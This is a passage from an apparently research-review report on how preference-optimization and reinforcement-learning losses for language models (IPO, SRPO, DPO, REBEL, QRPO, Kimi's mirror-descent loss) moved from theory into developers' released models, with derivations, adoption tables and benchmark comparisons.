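Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar worked on the IPO paper, the SRPO paper and Command A. He was the first author of the IPO paper at Google DeepMind and then moved to Cohere, where all five SRPO authors worked. Four of them, Azar, Eugene Choi, Matthieu Geist and Arash Ahmadian, are on Command A's author list, and the fifth, Olivier Pietquin, appears in the acknowledgements.

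SRPO's win over DPO and IPO at Cohere is therefore not an independent result. It is still stronger evidence than a benchmark in a paper, because Cohere had a commercial reason to pick whichever method worked best. The company also did not always favour its own methods. Its multilingual team used DPO, and its safety team chose IPO over SLiC based on its own tests.

### What Cohere did next

Cohere's later models show no sign that SRPO or IPO became the company's standard method. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, September 2026) describes a translation model that Cohere built on the same foundation as its general model Command A+. Cohere trained it in five steps and measured translation quality after each one, averaging over 14 languages and using a language model as the judge.

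| Training step | Quality |
|---|---|
| Broad supervised training | 71.3% |
| Supervised training on translation | 76.2% |
| DPO | 80.1% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 80.0% |
| Light DPO | 81.8% |

The two DPO steps account for 5.7 of the 10.5 points gained after the first step. The reinforcement learning step used GSPO, a method from the developers of Qwen. This step made translations more accurate in meaning but worsened them in a few languages with little training data, where the judge was weak. A second round of DPO, with a lower learning rate and data aimed at the remaining problems, fixed this. Kocmi and colleagues also credit DPO with improving an earlier model, Command A Translate.

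The developers didn't test IPO or SRPO, so their table can't show that DPO is better than either. Much of the gain probably comes from how they made the preference pairs. The model being trained wrote a translation, a second model marked its errors, and a third corrected them, for up to ten rounds. The developers used the corrected version as the winner and the original as the loser. The losers were the model's own mistakes, and the winners were similar to what it might have written, so a fixed dataset nearly covered the current model's responses.

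North Small Translate also learned to revise drafts, the ability that set SRPO apart, but it learned this from supervised examples. Choi and colleagues had argued against that approach because drafts with corrections are expensive to collect, and because a model trained on them may learn to answer from the prompt alone and ignore the draft. By 2026, Cohere could use a stronger model to write the corrections and a judge to discard those that brought no clear improvement, which removes most of the expense. Some examples also had tags marking the errors in the draft, which encourages the model to use the draft.

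For coding, Cohere stopped describing a preference stage. *Introducing North Mini Code* (June 2026) reports two rounds of supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks that unit tests can check, with a reward of 1 or 0 for each attempt. The reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench v2 and 3.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, two tests of practical programming. Although this training was aimed at passing tests, human annotators also preferred the final model's work to the supervised version's, with a win rate of 66.1% over 85 samples.

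Cohere trained North Mini Code with CISPO, an algorithm from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Cohere generated responses and trained on them at the same time, but it updated the copy of the model that generated them only every four training steps, so some responses came from a slightly outdated version. CISPO corrects for this with a weight on each token. CoPG was meant to make such weights unnecessary. Flet-Berliac was on the North Mini Code team, but Cohere chose CISPO and published no comparison between the two.

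Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, is the hardest case to judge. Cohere (2026) states in its documentation that it used "supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) techniques", but neither the documentation nor the Cohere Labs model card names a preference loss. "Reinforcement learning" could include SRPO, because *Command A* puts SRPO, IPO and DPO under that heading.

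### NVIDIA and Apertus

Two other developers have reported losses close to IPO's. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, an open model from June 2024, first with DPO and then with three rounds of reward-aware preference optimization. (NVIDIA shortens this to RPO, but it is unrelated to the RPO that adds a supervised term to DPO.) NVIDIA was concerned that DPO keeps widening the gap between the winning and losing responses even when the losing one is nearly as good, so the model unlearns good responses.

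The remedy uses the scores of a reward model. DPO's implied probability that the winner beats the loser is σ(β × gap). Reward-aware preference optimization trains the policy so that this probability matches σ(η × difference in reward), where η is a scaling factor. The loss is lowest when

gap = η × (r(winner) − r(loser)) / β.

The target is finite, as in IPO, and grows with the difference in reward, as in CoPG. NVIDIA used the method again in 2025 for the smaller Llama-Nemotron models, but used reinforcement learning for the preference stage of the largest one, Ultra. NVIDIA has therefore used the method in released models, although it arrived at the loss more from a practical observation about DPO than from a formal analysis.

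Apertus is a clearer example of theory in use. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built this open model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They aligned it with quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which researchers at EPFL had invented.

DPO compares two responses because it has to cancel the intractable sum Z. QRPO makes Z easy to calculate. It replaces each reward with the response's rank among responses from the reference policy, written q(y), which runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so

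Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1).

Once Z is known, a single response is enough for training, and the loss is

[q(y) − β log Z − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]².

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. The best response should then become about 10 times as likely as under the reference policy, and a middling one about 7% as likely. The target ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability can't go much above 1/β. χPO has a similar ceiling of 11 at this β when rewards run from 0 to 1, but it needs a second penalty to achieve it, while QRPO keeps the ordinary KL penalty and changes the reward. Developers have to estimate the ranks from a limited number of reference responses, so the estimates are least certain for the best responses, where the ratios are largest.

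### What other developers report

Developers that publish their methods have mostly turned to reinforcement learning, usually with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

The next table covers the Cohere, NVIDIA and Apertus models and the technical reports for Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral and Ministral 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, and DeepSeek-V3.2.

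| Model | Date of report | Preference or reinforcement learning method | Theory-derived algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | March 2025 | SRPO, IPO, DPO, CoPG | SRPO and IPO |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Reinforcement learning, with distillation of best-of-N samples | None of those covered so far |
| Llama-Nemotron | May 2025 | Reward-aware preference optimization, GRPO | Borderline |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | GRPO | None named |
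| Magistral | June 2025 | GRPO without a KL penalty | None named |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Reinforcement learning with a squared loss | Borderline |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | GRPO without a KL penalty | None named |
| Apertus | September 2025 | QRPO | QRPO |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO, then a variant of GRPO | None named |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | GRPO | None named |
| Ministral 3 | January 2026 | Online DPO, with GRPO for reasoning models | None named |
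| North Mini Code | June 2026 | CISPO | None named |
| North Small Translate | September 2026 | DPO, GSPO | None named |

Developers still use DPO, often alongside reinforcement learning. Mistral's online DPO is the closest to XPO of the methods these developers report, but Mistral reports no exploration bonus.

Based on this record, IPO and SRPO each count as "used" at one developer, and QRPO at another. None is standard. XPO, χPO and Nash-MD don't appear as training methods for any model in the table. Paulus and colleagues at Meta used a version of IPO-MD in their safety games, but that was a research project, so it counts as a test.

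### The companies where the algorithms began

Google DeepMind developed IPO and Nash-MD, but the Gemma 3 report names three of the company's other methods instead. BOND trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several trained policies. The report on Gemini 2.5, Google's leading model family of 2025, lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, but doesn't name a loss for any of them.

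Several inventors of XPO and χPO worked at Microsoft Research, but Microsoft's open model Phi-4, released in December 2024, was trained with two rounds of DPO. In one round, Microsoft built preference pairs around single tokens that made a correct final answer much more or less likely. This changed the training data but not the DPO loss.

### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say little about the loss functions they use to train their strongest models. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in 2022, including its use of PPO. In the 2025 GPT-5 system card, it disclosed only that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI has also offered DPO to customers fine-tuning its models. This shows that the company can run DPO at scale, but not that it uses DPO in its own training.

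Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) mentions human feedback, training on selected character traits and constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. Any of these could use PPO with a reward model, DPO, IPO or an unpublished loss.

This lack of disclosure is not evidence that the companies don't use theory-derived algorithms. If Cohere had documented Command A as briefly as it documented Command A+, there would be no public record that anyone had trained a released model with SRPO. The open reports also come from a particular group of developers, and the closed laboratories may well use different algorithms.

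### Support in software libraries

IPO, XPO and Nash-MD are available in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. IPO is a setting of the DPO trainer, so a developer who already uses DPO can switch by changing one option, but should then retune β. XPO and Nash-MD have had their own trainers since 2024. They take more work to run because they generate responses during training and need a judge or a reward model to compare the responses.

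By early 2026, TRL's developers had moved the XPO and Nash-MD trainers into an experimental section, where features can change or disappear without notice. IPO stayed in the main library as part of the DPO trainer. The move is a sign of low demand or too much maintenance work, not of poor algorithms. The trainers for online DPO and PPO went to the same section, even though Mistral reports using online DPO for its Ministral 3 models, released in December 2025, and OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT. Large developers mostly write their own training software, as Cohere did for Command A, so TRL is a better guide to what researchers and small teams try than to how the leading models are trained.

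## Did the theory reach practice in other forms?

Developers who have never reported using XPO or χPO still follow several recommendations from the theory. They train on fresh responses from the current model, add a supervised term to DPO, or fit rewards with a squared loss. Dates and citations suggest that preference theory caused little of this. Some of the practices are older than the theorems that explain them, and others grew out of separate research. The squared loss in Moonshot AI's Kimi models comes from reinforcement learning theory published between 2017 and 2020.

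### Fresh data from the current model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., April 2022) describes a roughly weekly cycle in which people compared responses from Anthropic's newest models and Anthropic retrained its reward model and policy on the results. For Llama 2 (July 2023), Meta also gathered new comparisons from the latest model before each round of training because, according to its report, a reward model loses accuracy once the policy writes responses unlike those in the training data. Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3 a year later but continued to collect new preference data. It trained the model in six rounds, mainly on preference pairs from the best models of earlier rounds.

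Song and colleagues published their coverage analysis in June 2024. As the first section explained, they proved that DPO needs data that cover every policy, while RLHF needs data that cover only policies near the reference. Both results start from the same assumption, that the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference policy. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to

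- C_all × √ε for DPO,
- C_near × √ε for RLHF.

C_all is the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) that any policy reaches. C_near is the largest ratio among policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest reward the reward model can output. Developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, so R is finite in practice. DPO's implied reward is a log-ratio, which has no natural limit. Song and colleagues prove that IPO fails in the same way without global coverage.

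The limit on KL divergence in the guarantee for RLHF is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, and a policy within it can make a response 485 million times as likely as the reference policy does. The theorem therefore shows that RLHF needs less coverage than DPO, but not that ordinary preference data provide enough.

The experiments with HyPO are more direct evidence, because HyPO differs from DPO only in its KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate on Reddit summaries from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On the conversation test MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

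A month before the coverage analysis, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Both used the IPO loss, so only the source of the responses differed. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced the human annotators. Offline training used its labels on a fixed dataset. Online training used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new pairs of responses from the current policy. Neither method therefore had more information about the "true" preferences.

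Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Tang and colleagues then investigated why.

- They saved every pair that online training had generated, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. This barely helped on three of the four datasets, although the data contained exactly the same responses. On the fourth, comparisons from Chat Arena, it closed much of the gap.
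- They trained offline on pairs written by the final online policy, which were of high quality. The result was only slightly better than the starting model.
- They checked how well each policy could tell winners from losers in the fixed dataset. Offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time and online policies slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses.

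What did improve offline training was data close to what the starting policy would write, which resembles the first stage of online training.

Tang and colleagues conclude that data coverage alone can't explain the gap. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues because the two groups mean different things by coverage. Tang and colleagues mean the range of responses in the training data, which shuffling doesn't change. In Song and colleagues' theorem, RLHF's advantage comes from measuring the KL penalty on the current policy's own samples. Shuffled data no longer come from the current policy, so they can't be used to measure the penalty this way, and their failure is compatible with the theorem.

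The comparison at equal KL divergence is harder to reconcile with the idea that offline policies were worse only because they drifted too far. If that were the reason, an offline policy that had drifted no further than an online one should do as well. One possible explanation is that KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a few ratios are very large, but neither group tested this.

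So developers were using fresh data before the theory explained part of its success. Song and colleagues offer their result as an explanation of earlier experiments, including those of Tang and colleagues. They took the concept of coverage from reinforcement learning research that goes back to at least 2008. Developers may have learned the general lesson from that older field, but the Llama 2 report justifies fresh data with an observation about reward models.

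### Llama 3's supervised term

Meta's version of DPO for Llama 3 adds a supervised term on the winner:

−log σ(β × gap) − 0.2 × log π(winner), with β = 0.1.

RPO, the algorithm from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, has the same form in practice. The paper justifies the term as pessimism. Meta instead wrote in its July 2024 report that the term stabilises training by preserving the desired format of responses and keeping the probability of the preferred response from falling.

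The Llama 3 report credits two other papers. *Smaug*, published in February 2024 by Pal and colleagues at Abacus.AI, showed that DPO's loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, and added a penalty to prevent this. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, published in April by Pang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, added the supervised term itself. After one round of training on school mathematics problems, their 70-billion-parameter model solved 73.1% of the GSM8K test with the term and 61.8% without it. RPO appeared in May, after both papers and two months before the Llama 3 report.

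The two justifications are more similar than they seem. The two policies in the IPO section's example have the same IPO loss, and they also have the same DPO loss. They give the winner, the loser and an unjudged third response probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.05, 0.03, 0.92). Meta's extra term is 0.14 for the first policy and 0.60 for the second. Keeping the winner likely leaves little probability for responses that no annotator has seen, which is also the goal of pessimism.

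They differ when the unseen response is good. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses lie on a line, so whatever makes the middle one better than one end makes the other end better still. Suppose all three start with a probability of one third and the data only show the middle response beating the worse end. A moderate DPO update could take the worse end to 9%, the middle to 24% and the unseen best response to 67%. This improves the policy even though the winner's probability falls. A supervised term would resist the change. Under pessimism, giving up this improvement is deliberate, because the data alone can't show that the extrapolation is right. For Meta it would be a side effect, and probably a small one, since its fresh preference pairs already contained some of the best responses its models could write.

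Supervised terms are also older than DPO. In 2022, OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to limit drops in scores on standard language tests. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI similarly added a supervised loss on hand-selected examples so that the model would not forget them or overfit to a limited set of training tasks. Cohere used similar supervised losses in Command A.

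Meta and the RPO paper therefore arrived at the same loss independently, within a few months of each other. Huang and colleagues later proved that the term doesn't guarantee pessimism, but this has little bearing on Meta's reason for using it. The theory that did reach Llama 3 was Pal and colleagues' simple point about DPO's loss.

### Mirror descent and REBEL

Mirror descent, the method behind Nash-MD, has a simpler form when each response has a reward. Every round solves the RLHF objective exactly, but with the latest policy as the reference in place of the original one:

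π_new(y) = π_prev(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The factors multiply from round to round, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. β therefore sets the size of each step but does not limit the total distance from the original model. Having no such limit is risky with a learned reward but safer when a program can check the answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that KL penalties have become less common in training on checkable answers, and that many developers of reasoning models turn them off.

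Computing Z is as impractical here as for DPO. In April 2024, Gao, Chang and colleagues removed it in *REBEL* by comparing two responses. They wanted a simpler replacement for PPO, which keeps four large models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network that predicts rewards. PPO's clipped updates also don't guarantee that the new policy stays close to the previous one.

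Each round of REBEL has three steps.

1. Sample one response from the current policy and another either from the same policy or from a fixed dataset.
2. Score both with the reward function.
3. Choose as the next policy the one that best predicts the difference in reward.

For the third step, let s(y) be the log-ratio log[π(y)/π_prev(y)]. The mirror descent formula implies that the difference in reward between two responses equals β × (s(y) − s(y′)), so REBEL minimises the average of

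[r(y) − r(y′) − β × (s(y) − s(y′))]².

If training brings this loss to zero for every pair, the new policy is exactly the mirror descent update. The gap from the best policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. Gao and colleagues also show that natural policy gradient, a classic method that requires too much computation for large language models, amounts to one approximate step on the same loss.

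In Gao and colleagues' own tests, which used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, REBEL beat PPO, DPO and RLOO. Cohere's CoPG, which appeared later in 2024, uses the same loss as REBEL but replaces the previous policy with a fixed reference policy.

### The loss behind Kimi k1.5 and K2

Moonshot AI derived its loss from the same formula. *Kimi k1.5*, first released in January 2025, describes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. Under the mirror descent formula, r(y) − β log Z = β × s(y) for each response. Moonshot AI turned this into a squared loss without pairing responses, so β log Z remains in the loss. The company first estimated this term from the sampled responses, then found that using their average reward, r̄, worked well. It also used this version for Kimi K2, a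 model with about a trillion parameters, according to its July 2025 report.

Apple described a third variant in its July 2024 technical report on the first Apple Intelligence models. The method samples several responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage, A(y), as its reward minus the average reward of the others. A KL penalty keeps each update close to the previous policy. Apple calls the method mirror descent with leave-one-out estimation and found it more effective than PPO. The objectives below use the same notation.

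| Method | Date | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL | April 2024 | Minimise [r(y) − r(y′) − β × (s(y) − s(y′))]² |
| Apple | July 2024 | Maximise average A(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_prev) |
| Kimi k1.5, as derived | January 2025 | Minimise [r(y) − β log Z − β × s(y)]² |
| Kimi k1.5 and K2, with the average reward | January and July 2025 | Minimise [r(y) − r̄ − β × s(y)]² |

The Kimi loss in the last row is nearly REBEL's. Suppose the developer samples several responses to a prompt and applies REBEL to all the possible pairs. Expanding the squares shows that

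Kimi loss = ½ × average REBEL loss + β² × (average of s(y))².

With many samples, the average of s(y) approaches −KL(π_prev ‖ π), so the extra term penalizes another measure of distance between the old policy and the new one. Replacing log Z with the average reward therefore makes the method penalize policy changes more than mirror descent does.

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, analyses this substitution. As its summary explains, the method makes more cautious updates, especially while the model still solves only a small fraction of the problems. The reason is visible in the exact minimum of the Kimi loss. Let z(y) = π(y)/π_prev(y). Minimising the loss while keeping the probabilities summed to 1 gives

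log z(y) + c × z(y) = (r(y) − r̄)/β,

where c is whatever positive number makes the sum come out right. The left side is the function that defines χPO, with a weight of c on the chi-squared part. Moonshot AI's loss thus contains a chi-squared penalty that nobody put there on purpose. The table shows its effect on a single update at β = 0.1.

| Correct answers before the update | After exact mirror descent | At the minimum of the Kimi loss |
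|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The difference almost disappears when β is large. At β = 1, a success rate of 1% rises to 2.7% under exact mirror descent and to 2.6% under the Kimi loss. The calculation also assumes unlimited samples and training that reaches the minimum, whereas a real update takes a limited number of steps on a limited number of responses. A cautious update is useful then, because a few lucky answers could otherwise change the model drastically.

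Chi-squared regularization and Kimi's loss have separate origins. The k1.5 report justifies using the average reward by its results and by the fact that β log Z approaches the expected reward as β grows. It does not mention chi-squared divergence or pessimism.

The use of mirror descent is a clear case of theory reaching practice. The k1.5 report names the method and cites three papers on it from 2019 and 2020, as well as a 2017 paper on learning from another policy's samples. One of the three, *On principled entropy exploration in policy optimization* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), combines exploration with mirror descent and proves that each update improves the policy. Its second author, Chenjun Xiao, is also on the k1.5 contributor list. As with Azar at Cohere, someone who had worked on the theory was there when the company trained the model.

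The k1.5 paper cites DPO but neither IPO nor REBEL, so REBEL looks like a parallel discovery from the same starting point. So does SPPO, a self-play method from May 2024 that uses almost the same squared loss, with win rates as the rewards and one half as their average. Apple based its method on *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, a 2020 paper by Tomar and colleagues that k1.5 also cites.

It is less clear how much the squared loss contributed to the Kimi models. The k1.5 report compares its method only with ReST, which trains on the best sampled responses and never lowers the probability of bad ones. The Kimi method needed fewer samples than ReST, and the report attributes this to learning from incorrect answers, which PPO and GRPO also do. Xu, Lu and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, were surprised at how little open-source work existed on an algorithm used to train two leading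 models.

To collect human comparisons, Apple sampled responses from a changing committee of models. Its report lists IPO and DPO among the methods used to train them. Apple therefore tested IPO, though its final models relied on other methods.

### Exploration when answers can be checked

Exact mirror descent works well even when correct answers are rare. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, seven exact updates at β = 1 raise its success rate above 50%. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that these updates converge to the original model restricted to its best responses. If the original model found one correct solution 8% of the time and another 2% of the time, the final model would keep both, giving them 80% and 20% of the time.

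In real training, the model has to find the correct answer by sampling. A batch of 16 responses to that problem contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. Otherwise every reward equals the average, 0, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. XPO addresses this difficulty in preference training. Training on checkable answers also tends to make a model's responses less varied, which makes new solutions even harder to find.

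Two of the research groups behind preference theory have applied exploration to LLM reasoning. Song, who led the coverage analysis, worked with Kempe and with Munos, who led the paper on Nash-MD. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (September 2025), they found that reinforcement learning can leave a model's output less varied than before, even on its training problems, and that the loss of variety on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones. Whole solutions are too diverse to count, but a mathematics problem usually gets only a limited number of different final answers, so one of their methods counts how often each answer has appeared and gives a bonus to rare ones, as classic optimistic algorithms do. Another penalizes repeated answers within a batch. Both methods improved the accuracy of Llama and Qwen models on competition mathematics and reduced the loss of variety.

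Tuyls, Foster, Krishnamurthy and Ash published *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* a month later. Foster and Krishnamurthy also helped invent XPO. The paper's bonus rewards responses whose internal representations in the model differ from those of other responses, which is closer to measuring uncertainty than XPO's is. On the AIME 2024 competition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved as many problems within 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained version did within 256. This comparison measures the chance of at least one success in many attempts, where variety helps most, so it is weaker evidence about the quality of a single answer.

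In *Reasoning with Exploration*, first released in June 2025, Cheng, Huang and colleagues observed that a model's entropy was higher at pivotal steps, when it checked its own work, and in rarely used lines of reasoning. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. They added a capped bonus for high-entropy tokens to PPO and GRPO, which substantially improved the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft Research, but this was a research experiment and not part of a released model's training. The method is also unrelated to XPO's argument for optimism.

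Developers encourage exploration in simpler ways. Moonshot AI sampled Kimi K2's responses at a high temperature early in reinforcement learning and lowered it later. Raising the temperature makes all unlikely tokens more common, including nonsensical ones. At a temperature of 2, for example, a token with a probability of 1% competing against one with 99% would appear about 9% of the time. XPO's bonus, by contrast, loses its influence as evidence accumulates against a response. The Kimi K2 report presents the temperature schedule as a practical finding from creative writing and complex reasoning. Moonshot had already used another method for k1.5, giving more training time to problems the model often failed.

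Mistral tried an explicit entropy bonus for Magistral but dropped it because its effect varied too much between datasets. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was mathematics alone, and rose too far when it was mathematics and code together. Mistral instead loosened the clipping rule in GRPO so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, an idea from ByteDance's DAPO method. Theorists have tested their ideas about exploration in new experiments, but the methods developers use for it have a separate, largely empirical origin.

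### Chi-squared penalties when choosing among sampled responses

A developer can also improve answers without training by using best-of-N sampling, which means sampling N responses and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. This can overoptimize too, because a larger N makes it more likely that the samples include a response the reward model scores too highly.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), from the research group behind χPO, analyses this problem. It proves that, for a given amount of reward error, every selection method has some unavoidable shortfall, which is larger when coverage is poor, meaning that the model rarely produces good responses. Best-of-N can be close to optimal if coverage is good and the developer picks N well, but a large N can lead it to select responses that the reward model overrates.

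The proposed alternative uses a chi-squared penalty on its own, without the KL part that χPO needed. The best policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. χPO needed the KL part to recover rewards from the policy, but here the reward model supplies them directly. The method estimates λ from the N samples, discards responses that score below it, and accepts each of the others with a probability that grows with its score.

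Suppose about half of a model's responses are good and half are mediocre, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. About one response in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 2. Best-of-N returns a bad response whenever one appears among the samples, which happens 1% of the time for N = 10, 63% for N = 1,000 and nearly always for N = 10,000. With β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy has a cutoff of 0.80 and gives a bad response 1.2% of the time. Drawing more samples only brings the selection closer to this policy. In experiments on mathematics and general knowledge questions, best-of-N also often got worse at large N, while the chi-squared method largely avoided the decline.

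In the example, best-of-10 does about as well as the chi-squared method, and the two differ only when far more responses are sampled. Developers often sample only a few responses when they prepare training data. Cohere's polishing phase, for instance, kept the best of four, and a mistake that occurs in one of every 1,000 responses would appear in a batch of that size only 0.4% of the time. None of the developers discussed here has reported using the chi-squared method to select responses.

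## Why have most of them not become standard?

The reasons differ between algorithms. IPO and χPO guard against training that goes too far, but developers get much of the same protection by stopping training early. XPO helps when a model almost never produces the best answer, but many developers could get that answer from a stronger model. From early 2025, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also drew effort away from preference training. It is also true that data matter more than the loss and that companies keep their methods secret, but these facts explain less than they appear to.

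### Do data matter more than the loss?

If they do, new preference pairs should change benchmark scores much more than a new algorithm. Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 datasets and compared DPO with PPO on five of them. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), the reports on two families of open models, compare older preference data with new. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO with SimPO on the same pairs. The table gives differences in average benchmark score, though each study used its own benchmarks.

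| Source | What changed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Worst to best of 14 datasets | 9.5 |
| *Tulu 3* | Public UltraFeedback data to a new mix | 1.8 (8B model), 3.3 (70B) |
| *Olmo 3* | Previous model's pairs to new pairs | 4.9 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13B to 70B reward model, with PPO | 0.6 |
| Ivison and colleagues | DPO to PPO | 0.7 |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | SimPO to DPO | 1.0 |

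The 9.5-point range that Ivison and colleagues found overstates how much a developer's choice of dataset matters in practice. Two of the 14 datasets consist of votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and training on them made the model much less safe. Without those two, the range is 4.8 points. A subtler change to the data, ranking UltraFeedback's responses by separate ratings for each aspect of quality instead of one overall rating, raised the average by only 0.7 points, the same as switching from DPO to PPO.

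The improvement in *Olmo 3* came, unexpectedly, from making the losing responses worse. Its developers first used newer models to write the responses and a newer judge to rank them, but this did not raise the scores. They suspect that the responses were all so good that winners and losers hardly differed. Deliberately making the losers worse raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4. A simpler rule, with a 32-billion-parameter model writing every winner and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writing every loser, gave 57.6 without any judge. Using both kinds of pair together gave 60.4. The analyses behind IPO and χPO take the pairs as given, so they don't cover how to choose losers. However, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that pairs made by the simpler rule underperformed in training a 1-billion-parameter model.

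Data usually matter more than the loss, but this doesn't fully explain why developers turn down better losses, since they can change both and IPO takes no more compute than DPO. The gains from new losses are also too small to detect without many training runs, and a developer with enough compute for 20 runs will probably learn more by trying 20 datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares datasets in this way, training each model on every dataset with the same DPO loss and settings.

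Lambert states the practitioners' view: "The algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data." He also worked on Tülu 3 and with Ivison, so these sources are not independent. Li separately reached a similar ranking and found that the choice among five training methods changed scores by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH, a harder test. Li compares this to generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator. A 2018 study found that most variants of these networks did no better than the original in a fair comparison.

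### The move to checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers takes its reward from a program, so it needs no preference pairs. *Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024, although others had already trained models on mathematics this way. At first it was a minor final step in training. It raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3's score on GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, but raised its average over all benchmarks only from 64.4 to 64.8.

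*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the typical open recipe of 2024 as supervised training, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, led developers to make large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of the recipe that year. In 2026, developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one. Interconnects, Lambert's publication, lists the training stages of two leading Chinese models from early 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Both lists go from supervised training to reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage.

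This removed much of the need for pessimism, because a program that checks answers makes few mistakes for a policy to exploit. *Olmo 3* dropped the KL penalty from this stage and reports that this did not cause overoptimization. But it also used a language model to score open-ended chat, and such a judge can be wrong in the way χPO's analysis describes. The problem XPO addresses, finding rare good answers, also remains.

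The timing explains some algorithms' lack of adoption better than others'. XPO appeared eight months before R1 and χPO six, so developers had little time to try them while preference training was still the main concern. But IPO had 15 months, during which DPO was at its most popular, and still didn't catch on. Some developers also adopted new losses after R1. Cohere reported using SRPO in March 2025, and Apertus reported using QRPO that September.

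In 2026, preference pairs are still useful for purposes such as learning from a stronger model after imitation has stopped working. *Olmo 3* reports that further supervised training on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model lowered a reasoning model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with much weaker ones, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Reinforcement learning also worked better after DPO, reaching a final average of 74.1 compared with 71.9 without it, though each figure comes from a single run.

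Preference pairs also help with qualities that no program can check. In the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, DPO raised the score from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9.

Developers who still use preference pairs mostly use DPO or something close to it. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a model trained with DPO on Olmo 3's pairs, and Cohere used DPO for translation the same month. Lambert gives two more examples from late 2025, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. NVIDIA combined DPO with a second loss, and Liquid AI divided the log-ratios by response length.

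### Can an algorithm work when its proof does not apply?

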